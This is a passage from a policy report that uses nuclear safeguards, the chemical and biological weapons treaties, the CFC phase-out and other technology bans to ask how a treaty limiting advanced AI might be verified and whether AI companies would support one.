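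Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get bigger. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors could measure that to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. They also need cameras, seals and frequent visits to make up for this uncertainty.

Another problem is that enriching uranium for civilian use takes most of the effort needed to make bomb material. Natural uranium contains about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand. Enrichment removes the other atoms, nearly all of them in the early stages. The table follows the seven useful atoms. The last column uses the industry's standard measure of enrichment effort and assumes that the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste.

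| Material | Uranium-235 | Atoms left, of 1,000 | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 1,000 | 0% |
| Typical reactor fuel | 5% | 140 | about 70% |
| Iran's most enriched uranium | 60% | 12 | about 98% |
| Weapons-grade uranium | 90% | 8 | 100% |

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb. A country that makes its own reactor fuel therefore has the equipment to make bomb material and, if it keeps a large stock of fuel, has already done most of the enrichment work. A country that imports its fuel has no such equipment and has done none of the enrichment. Both are exercising the same right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

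### India, Iraq and North Korea

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT, so it broke no promise under Article II. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions on exports and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Many developing countries saw this as rich countries taking back part of what Article IV had promised.

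Iraq had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at the same site as the buildings they had been visiting. They had been checking that Iraq's declarations were correct, but had few powers to find out whether the declarations were complete.

The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to fix weaknesses in its inspections. A country that accepts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines and its production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places the country has not declared, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. Most countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a government hiding nuclear work can decline it.

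In North Korea the inspectors did detect cheating. The country made its first full declaration in 1992, and laboratory analysis soon suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X of the treaty allows a country to leave with three months' notice, so a government can build up civilian nuclear technology as a member, then leave and keep it.

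Even so, the consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection. Dozens of countries have nuclear industries today, but only nine have nuclear weapons, and of those nine only North Korea had ever promised under Article II not to acquire them. This is a much safer outcome than the consultants expected from inspection. Safeguards are not the only reason for it, since American weapons also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan.

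### Iran's enrichment dispute

Iran says Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium. Its opponents object that its programme goes well beyond what a peaceful country would need. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to keep only a small stock, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%.

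By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at that level, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could be enough for up to 10 bombs, though he said this did not mean that Iran had one.

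On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA within weeks. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

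Negotiators have repeatedly come close to a new version of the bargain. In talks on 26 February 2026, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years, then resume it on a limited scale under broad IAEA oversight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. A second war broke out two days later. A June memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

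The fighting resumed, and on 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such report in 20 years. Russia and China voted against. The council is unlikely to act because both can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry responded by blaming any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks.

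By November, talks had stalled over the uranium stock, which Iran refuses to send abroad. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

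In December Iran's diplomats in Vienna argued that neither the NPT nor any other binding agreement limits enrichment to 3%, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). They are right that the NPT sets no such limit. Their opponents can reply that the right in Article IV depends on complying with Article II, and that the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. Both arguments are possible because the negotiators of 1968 protected civilian technology without defining where civilian use ends. Leaving this undefined helped them get signatures, but it allowed a country under inspection to come within weeks of having bomb material.

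Iran's case is a failure of enforcement more than of detection. Inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had and how far it had enriched it until other governments bombed its nuclear sites and Iran shut the inspectors out. Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in late 2025 IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought it wanted to stay, according to the Israeli think tank INSS (2025). Membership still has some value to Iran because its claim to a right to enrich rests entirely on the treaty.

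### Did the public defend nuclear power?

Voters in several countries helped to get rid of nuclear power stations, though people who compare an AI ban to a ban on nuclear energy usually assume that the public would have fought to keep them. Austria had finished building a plant at Zwentendorf when 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Italians rejected nuclear power again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. Germany, whose politicians had once fought to protect their nuclear industry from the NPT, shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

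Some countries have reversed decisions to give up nuclear power. Sweden decided on a phase-out after a 1980 referendum but now plans new reactors. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government approved a bill that year to bring nuclear power back. Public opinion shifted with energy prices, worries about the climate and the time since the last accident. A worldwide ban would have to survive such shifts in many countries at once.

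It is also much easier for one country to give up nuclear power than for every country to do so. Italy closed its reactors and bought electricity from France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. A global ban would have removed that option and required France's agreement. The national phase-outs are therefore good evidence that voters will sometimes give up a useful technology, but weak evidence that all governments would.

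Countries that rejected nuclear power at home did not try to prohibit it elsewhere through the NPT. According to the Acronym Institute, small island states and a few northern countries expressed deep concern about the nuclear industry at the 1995 conference that extended the treaty indefinitely, but none attacked the principle of peaceful use. Austria, which still bans nuclear power stations, hosts the IAEA in Vienna.

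The nuclear case is better evidence that governments will protect a technology than that the public will. In 1970 nuclear power produced under 2% of the world's electricity, so Mexico and West Germany were defending benefits they mostly expected to receive later, as many governments now are with AI.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy is a well-defined set of techniques that uses specific materials, found unevenly around the world. About 30 countries run some 400 power reactors, so the IAEA can list the places it needs to watch. Because the industry is so specialised, inspections reveal few unrelated secrets. AI, by contrast, runs in ordinary data centres, offices and phones, and any complete list of its users would quickly go out of date.

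Safeguards also depend on a kilogram of plutonium being in only one place at a time. If someone steals it, the accounts no longer balance. Someone who steals an AI model copies it and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds every declared model where it should be still can't tell whether one was stolen. Computer chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, but chips have no equivalent of an enrichment level that separates ordinary uses from dangerous ones.

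Inspectors also benefit from the time it takes to turn reactor fuel into a bomb. A country with ordinary fuel has to enrich it further and then build a weapon, and the IAEA schedules its inspections according to how long that takes. There may be no such interval for a chatbot that can already help plan a military operation. A limit on training compute would be meant to create one by stopping developers before they reached a dangerous level of capability, but nobody knows where that level is nearly as precisely as the IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material.

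Countries proposing a peaceful-use bargain also need something to offer. In 1968 a few countries controlled reactor technology that many others wanted, and they could promise it to countries that signed the treaty. AI companies already sell their services in most countries, and anyone can download some capable models for free. Promising access to civilian AI would therefore win over fewer governments than promising reactors did, unless the offer included something still scarce, such as advanced chips or the most capable models.

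## What happened when treaties reached chemical and biotechnology firms?

Nuclear safeguards cover a small, specialised industry. But ordinary factories and laboratories can make poison gas or grow dangerous germs, so treaties against those weapons affected thousands of companies that had never worked on weapons. Neither the chemical industry nor the drug industry strongly opposed banning the weapons themselves. Chemical manufacturers also accepted international inspectors and helped write the inspection rules. American drug companies opposed routine inspection, and the treaty on biological weapons still has no inspectors.

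### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993. Both use a general purpose criterion, a rule that defines what is forbidden by its intended use. A list of forbidden substances alone would have outlawed chemicals that industry needs and missed any poison invented later.

In Article I of the BWC, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine company may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test its product, but a country could not justify tonnes of dried anthrax spores as peaceful.

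Article II of the CWC treats every toxic chemical and its ingredients as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against gas attacks and law enforcement. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and textile dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The treaty allows an ink maker to buy it by the tonne but prohibits an army from stockpiling it to make mustard gas.

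In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, which comes from a South American frog and is on none of the treaty's lists. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the CWC. According to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its source. Using epibatidine for murder was therefore illegal, even though the painkiller research was legal. A similar rule applies to tear gas, which police may use against rioters but armies may not use as a method of warfare.

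The general purpose criterion lets an industry keep operating because it does not make any product illegal merely for being dangerous. But inspectors cannot tell what a drum's owner plans to do with its contents by weighing them, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention added a detailed system of reporting and inspection.

### How the chemical inspections work

The CWC sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since many could switch to making weapons. The schedules determine what governments must report, but they do not limit what the treaty bans. Chlorine, for example, is not on any schedule, but using it as a weapon still violates the treaty.

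| Category | Examples | Civilian uses | Yearly amount that usually triggers a declaration | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Very few, mostly research | 100 grams | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks, dyes | 1 tonne | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics | 30 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone and thousands more | Nearly every industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

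Every year governments declare what their plants did in the previous year and, for scheduled chemicals, what they expect the plants to do in the next, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Inspectors then visit some of the plants to check that the declarations are right and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They give 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days' notice for Schedule 3 and other plants.

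The 200 industry inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. Governments have declared about 5,000 industrial sites that inspectors may visit, so the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, though inspectors visit plants handling the more dangerous chemicals much more often. The OPCW plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, which would return it to its usual number before the pandemic. It has warned that travel costs and poor security in several countries may prevent it from doing them all.

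A government that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, whether or not the site was declared. The suspected country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Diplomats may have worried about retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

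Challenge inspections alarmed armies as well as companies, because an inspector looking for nerve gas might see a secret aircraft. Negotiators therefore agreed on managed access, which lets the inspected side limit what inspectors see. Staff can lock papers in a safe, switch off computers and cover equipment, as Vaynman and Volpe describe. If they refuse access to something, they must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. A company might refuse to explain its production process but let inspectors test residue from a pipe. The inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the test does not reveal the company's recipe.

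The inspectors' files were another worry, since a leak could help a company's competitors. The OPCW has strict rules on confidential information because its inspections are so intrusive, according to its *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). The commission settles disputes over alleged leaks, and it exists because companies and governments would not have allowed inspections with only a promise of confidentiality.

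### Why chemical companies came round

Serious talks on a chemical weapons ban began in 1980. Vice President George Bush presented an American plan in Geneva in 1984, according to Carnahan's *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. After that, much of the negotiation was about how to check civilian factories.

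American companies mainly feared losing trade secrets, being prosecuted or sued under the laws implementing the treaty, disruption to trade, and the cost of complying, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the big producers, responded by running seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, one of several briefing sheets from the campaign for ratification. Governments held practice inspections too. Industry representatives also helped draft the reporting forms, the inspection procedures and the protections for business secrets, and the association later called the result "reasonable and manageable".

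Vaynman and Volpe think chemical firms were fairly easy to persuade. By the 1990s their technology was mature and widely known, so a competitor would learn little from seeing most plants. The firms were also used to inspectors, because governments had long regulated them to prevent accidents and pollution.

The treaty also made staying out expensive, because from 2000 its members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that the United States could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". That was under 2% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. A loss that small probably would not have won over companies that expected inspections to ruin them. Many companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, which none of them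 sold.

Support was not unanimous. *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the National Center for Public Policy Research (1997), warned that up to 8,000 American companies might face new reporting duties and that many did not know it. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC* counted only about 140 companies as likely to face routine inspections. Both figures could be right, since the first covers reporting and the second covers inspections. Opponents also thought the government's own trial inspections showed that companies would lose confidential information, while the manufacturers' association thought its trials had shown how to protect it.

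At a Senate hearing on 15 April 1997, Webber testified for the treaty, while owners of smaller businesses complained about the burden. Large companies, by contrast, could afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they had written much of the rulebook. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. American law later allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. These exceptions weakened the system, and any other government could cite them to justify its own.

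The industry's support has lasted, within limits. ICCA, the chemical industry's international association, has complained that some of the OPCW's work on plant safety could imply that the industry is fundamentally unsafe, and it wants the OPCW to keep more closely to the treaty.

### Who broke the chemical ban

The worst violations have come from governments, and routine factory inspections could have done little to stop them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the following year. President Bashar al-Assad still kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

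After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors back in. They learned that more than 100 sites may have been involved in Assad's chemical weapons programme. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but local officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. The OPCW had found 26 gaps in Syria's declarations since 2014, and Syria had resolved seven of them. According to Koblentz, the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

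Each side in the war in Ukraine has accused the other of using chemical weapons, and the OPCW has several times confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas. Chemical weapons were also used in assassination attempts, in the Navalny case and in the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

None of these cases involved a commercial company secretly making weapons at a plant that inspectors routinely visited. Inspections may have deterred companies and governments from trying, or few may have wanted to. Either way, the Syrian case is a warning about cheating by governments, which can hide weapons on military bases and reject the findings. It is much weaker evidence that allowing a civilian chemical industry made the ban fail.

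### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Biological weapons were unpopular with generals when the BWC talks began. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, partly because they seemed to have little military use, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, so the negotiators left verification out of the treaty. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

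The Americans misjudged the Soviet Union, which expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

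Inspectors would have struggled even with access. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. A small stock of bacteria can also grow into a large one within days, so measuring quantity is of little use, though it is more useful for chemicals such as thiodiglycol.

The biotechnology industry barely existed when the treaty opened for signature in 1972. Scientists developed a practical method of splicing genes in 1973, and by 2000 American regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. When governments returned to the question of inspection, they were dealing with a much larger industry.

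### The protocol that Washington rejected

From 1995 to 2001, members of the BWC negotiated a legally binding protocol to the treaty. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. Countries would have had to declare biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. A new organisation would have handled the declarations and made a limited number of randomly chosen visits, with managed access. It could also have investigated suspected violations.

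PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, was willing to accept investigations when there was evidence of a violation, but it objected to routine visits. Its members feared that visitors could learn their production methods or take their microbes. A company may spend years breeding or engineering a strain that makes a drug efficiently, and someone who takes a few cells can grow the strain themselves. Companies also feared that customers who heard of a visit would assume the company had been caught making weapons.

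On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would do little to deter cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The other countries decided not to go on without the United States. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, it agreed only to hold annual meetings.

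Vaynman and Volpe argue that commercial secrecy largely explains why the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty did not. They score the two technologies identically on their two measures. Both are hard to tell apart from civilian technology, and businesses use both widely while armed forces use them little. To explain the difference, they look instead at how strongly each industry objected. That is plausible, but it means their two measures alone did not predict the difference.

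Besides commercial confidentiality, Daley lists disputes over biodefence and export controls as causes of the rejection. In September 2001, weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed that the US government had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to learn what enemies could do. Officials regarded these projects as defensive, but a foreign inspector might have taken them for a weapons programme, so the government had its own secrets to protect.

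The dispute over export controls was older. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western countries, had coordinated limits on sales of equipment and materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Iran and several developing countries argued that the BWC entitled them to peaceful technology and wanted the controls relaxed, but the United States refused. This dispute would have remained even if the protocol had fully protected trade secrets.

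The timing also suggests that the companies were not solely responsible. They had objected for years while the Clinton administration stayed in the talks, although it did try to limit the visits. The United States rejected the protocol outright six months after George W. Bush took office with a much more sceptical view of arms control. Britain and Germany also have large drug companies, and both governments supported finishing the protocol. The comparison is imperfect, because American biotechnology firms led the world and so had more secrets to lose. The industry probably made it much easier for the United States to reject the protocol, but the government was hiding biodefence work and doubted the protocol's value, so it had enough reason to reject it without the industry's objections.

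### The talks in 2026

The same treaty members are now trying again. Since 2022 a working group has discussed seven subjects, including verification. It met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93.5% of the text of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last session is due on 7–11 December. The group works by consensus, so one country can block the entire report.

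The draft would set up another group to discuss what a verification system might cover, so even full agreement would not create inspectors. Delegates were still arguing over that group's agenda and whether any future arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the report at recent sessions. An Italian ambassador who helped launch the process warned that without agreement it "risks imploding".

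Trade controls are again among the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some governments pressing for easier access to biological materials and equipment while others defend their right to refuse a sale. CBW Events' daily coverage of the August session recorded no dispute over companies' secrets. That fits the view that commercial secrecy was only part of the problem in 2001, but it does not show that drug companies have changed their minds, because nobody has yet proposed specific visits for them to object to.

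CBW Events also credits the BWC with helping to keep biological weapons from spreading as many people feared. The treaty made them disreputable, and most governments seem never to have wanted them much. A ban without inspectors can apparently hold reasonably well when the weapon is unattractive, but the Soviet programme shows that it can fail when a government wants the weapon anyway.

### Which industry do AI companies resemble?

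AI companies resemble the chemical manufacturers of the 1980s in some ways. A few large developers do most of the frontier work at sites that are hard to hide, and they could help design inspections, as the chemical companies did.

AI companies' secrets are much more like those of drug companies than those of chemical companies. A thief can copy a model as easily as regrow a drug maker's strain from a few cells. Daley warns that a monitor checking a training run could learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process. AI also changes quickly, so a glimpse of a competitor's methods is worth far more than a glimpse of an old chemical plant. AI companies also lack the chemical industry's long experience with government inspectors, so a government that wanted them to accept foreign inspectors might do well to send its own first.

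The Pentagon might object to inspections of data centres that serve military programmes, even if every AI company agreed to be inspected. Biodefence laboratories raised the same problem. Managed access helped with this in the chemical treaty by letting sites cover sensitive equipment such as control panels, but covering a computer will not hide what it is doing.

A bigger difference is what the companies would give up. Chemical manufacturers did not sell nerve gas, and drug companies did not sell anthrax bombs, so they lost no customers when those weapons were banned. Some AI companies already sell to armed forces, and several are trying to build the most capable systems they can. The chemical industry's cooperation is therefore an encouraging precedent for banning a particular AI weapon that few companies make, but much less so for limiting how capable AI may become, because that limit would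 apply to the companies' own product.

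## Have profitable technologies ever been prohibited?

Governments have banned a profitable product worldwide at least once. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean electronic parts. The CFC ban is the best counterexample to the claim that useful technologies are too valuable to prohibit. The bans on blinding lasers, human cloning and supersonic flight over land are weaker counterexamples, because hardly anyone was making money from what they prohibited.

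### Why DuPont came to support a CFC ban

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant danger, but fought regulation in the meantime. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

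CFCs then became less profitable. American consumers turned against aerosol sprays, and the government banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. Producers had more factories than they needed, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. DuPont had found several possible substitutes, but they were either toxic or too expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

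In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont broke with the rest of the industry and supported an international limit on CFC production. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had come to see regulation as a business opportunity. Substitutes for CFCs would probably sell for five to ten times as much as common CFCs, and only a few large companies had the skills to make them. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules sooner or later, and it preferred a treaty that would bind its European competitors too.

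In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. The company said it had simply followed the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing supports DuPont's account, but the company was already well prepared to leave the business. It had revived its research on substitutes in 1986 and spent over $30 million on it in 1988, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). CFCs also made up only about 2% of its sales. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that Congress was meanwhile considering a bill that went further than the treaty.

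Customers put up little resistance because CFCs were a small part of what they made or bought. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4%. In the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, a spokesman for food packaging makers, who were also giving up CFCs, expected no noticeable cost to consumers. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped needing to clean them, without waiting for DuPont's substitutes. DuPont therefore lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

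### How the Montreal Protocol spread to every country

The original Montreal Protocol froze CFC production and then required cuts totalling 50% by 1999. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production completely by 2000. They could tighten the limits quickly because chemical companies had shown that substitutes were feasible, and the companies invested in substitutes because they expected tighter limits.

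The treaty also made staying out costly. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries that had not joined, and they later stopped importing refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from those countries. A country that exported refrigerators therefore had a good reason to join even if it cared little about ozone. The Chemical Weapons Convention used trade restrictions in much the same way.

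Developing countries objected that industrialised countries, which consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs, had caused the problem. But developing countries' consumption was growing rapidly, so the treaty could not succeed without them. It gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the industrialised countries created a fund to help pay for the change. The industrialised countries refused to make companies license their technology, which protected DuPont's advantage.

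The Montreal Protocol allowed exceptions where substitutes were not ready. Asthma inhalers used CFCs for years after spray cans stopped using them, and factories could still use CFCs as ingredients that were used up in making other products. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, a 2018 review, credits the treaty with halting 99% of global production of the chemicals it covers. Compliance is also unusually easy to check because CFCs can be measured in the air, where training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. When new emissions of a banned CFC appeared in the 2010s, scientists detected them in the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

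AI companies have some of DuPont's reasons to support a treaty. The heads of the largest developers said in September 2026 that they would rather slow down together than alone. But DuPont expected to earn more after the ban, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no safer, more expensive product to sell in place of AI. A ban on superintelligence would at least let them keep selling their current models, which could partly serve as the substitute. Whether that would satisfy them depends on how much of their value comes from what investors expect them to build next.

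Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that even climate change would follow the CFC pattern, because the costs of preventing it would fall heavily on particular industries. The costs of a ban on AI would too.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision" and agreed not to transfer them to anyone. The ban does not cover lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, or blindness that a legitimate military laser causes by accident. Laser makers could go on selling to surgeons, factories and telephone companies. An eye surgeon's laser can also blind someone, but the ban does not apply to it because it was not designed as a weapon.

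Countries gave up little by banning blinding lasers. A Chinese state company had been advertising a portable one, and the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes as well as gunsights, but neither country depended on such weapons. Armies had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The Red Cross and others also campaigned early, before many soldiers had been blinded and before companies had built up a large business.

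The protocol banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and a dishonest government could describe a blinding laser as a device for disabling cameras. The laser's power and wavelength might show otherwise, because they affect what it does to an eye. Many AI models have no comparable design features that would show they were meant for a weapon, so the laser ban is a better precedent for banning a finished AI weapon than for banning the model that runs it.

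### Cloning and gene-edited babies

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many governments prohibited cloning people. A treaty was harder to agree on because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead, and the United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Even so, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby.

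Scientists have also mostly refrained from heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The best-known exception is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

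The restrictions on human cloning and heritable gene editing have cost companies little, because the markets they closed were small and doubtful. Cloned animals often died young or had serious abnormalities, so few parents would have wanted to clone a child. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing embryos before pregnancy. Companies can also still sell gene editing that treats a patient without affecting the patient's children, which is a larger market. Regulators approved the first such treatment in 2023.

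That could change. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to study embryo editing, so the field may soon have investors who would lose money from continued restraint, as AI has had for years.

### Supersonic flight over the United States

Since 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has prohibited civil aircraft from flying over the country faster than sound without special permission. An aircraft at that speed creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a sonic boom, which sounds like thunder. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency imposed the ban because researchers could not say how much boom people would tolerate and nobody could reliably control it, not because the agency objected to the speed itself.

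The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, when no American airline had a supersonic service. Congress had ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so the ban mainly affected Concorde, which Britain and France had built. Concorde could still fly to New York over the Atlantic, and other passengers could take ordinary jets. The ban did not apply to the armed forces, which made it the reverse of the nuclear bargain, where military use is restricted and civilian use is allowed.

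In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, partly so that the United States would lead the world in supersonic aviation. A year later the agency proposed limiting the sonic boom instead of the speed. Operators would have to show that any boom reaching the ground had a pressure of no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly 20 times that. The public could comment until 17 August 2026, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expected opposition from environmental and noise groups in its summary, *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The president's order set a deadline of 6 June 2027 for the final standards.

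The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted more than 50 years, then began to lapse when engineers found ways to avoid the sonic boom and the government wanted the industry. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the FAA already thought in 1973 that boom-free supersonic flight might become possible, and it kept a permit system so that future aircraft could demonstrate it. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise calls for a prohibition that ends once scientists agree the technology is safe. But nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence would stay under control that is as simple as measuring a sonic boom with a microphone.

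### The airliners that delegates feared in 1932

The closest precedent for banning military AI by controlling civilian AI is a failed attempt from the 1930s. In February 1932, delegates from about 60 countries met in Geneva to negotiate disarmament. Many British politicians and writers believed that bombers could win a war in days by destroying cities. In November, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through."

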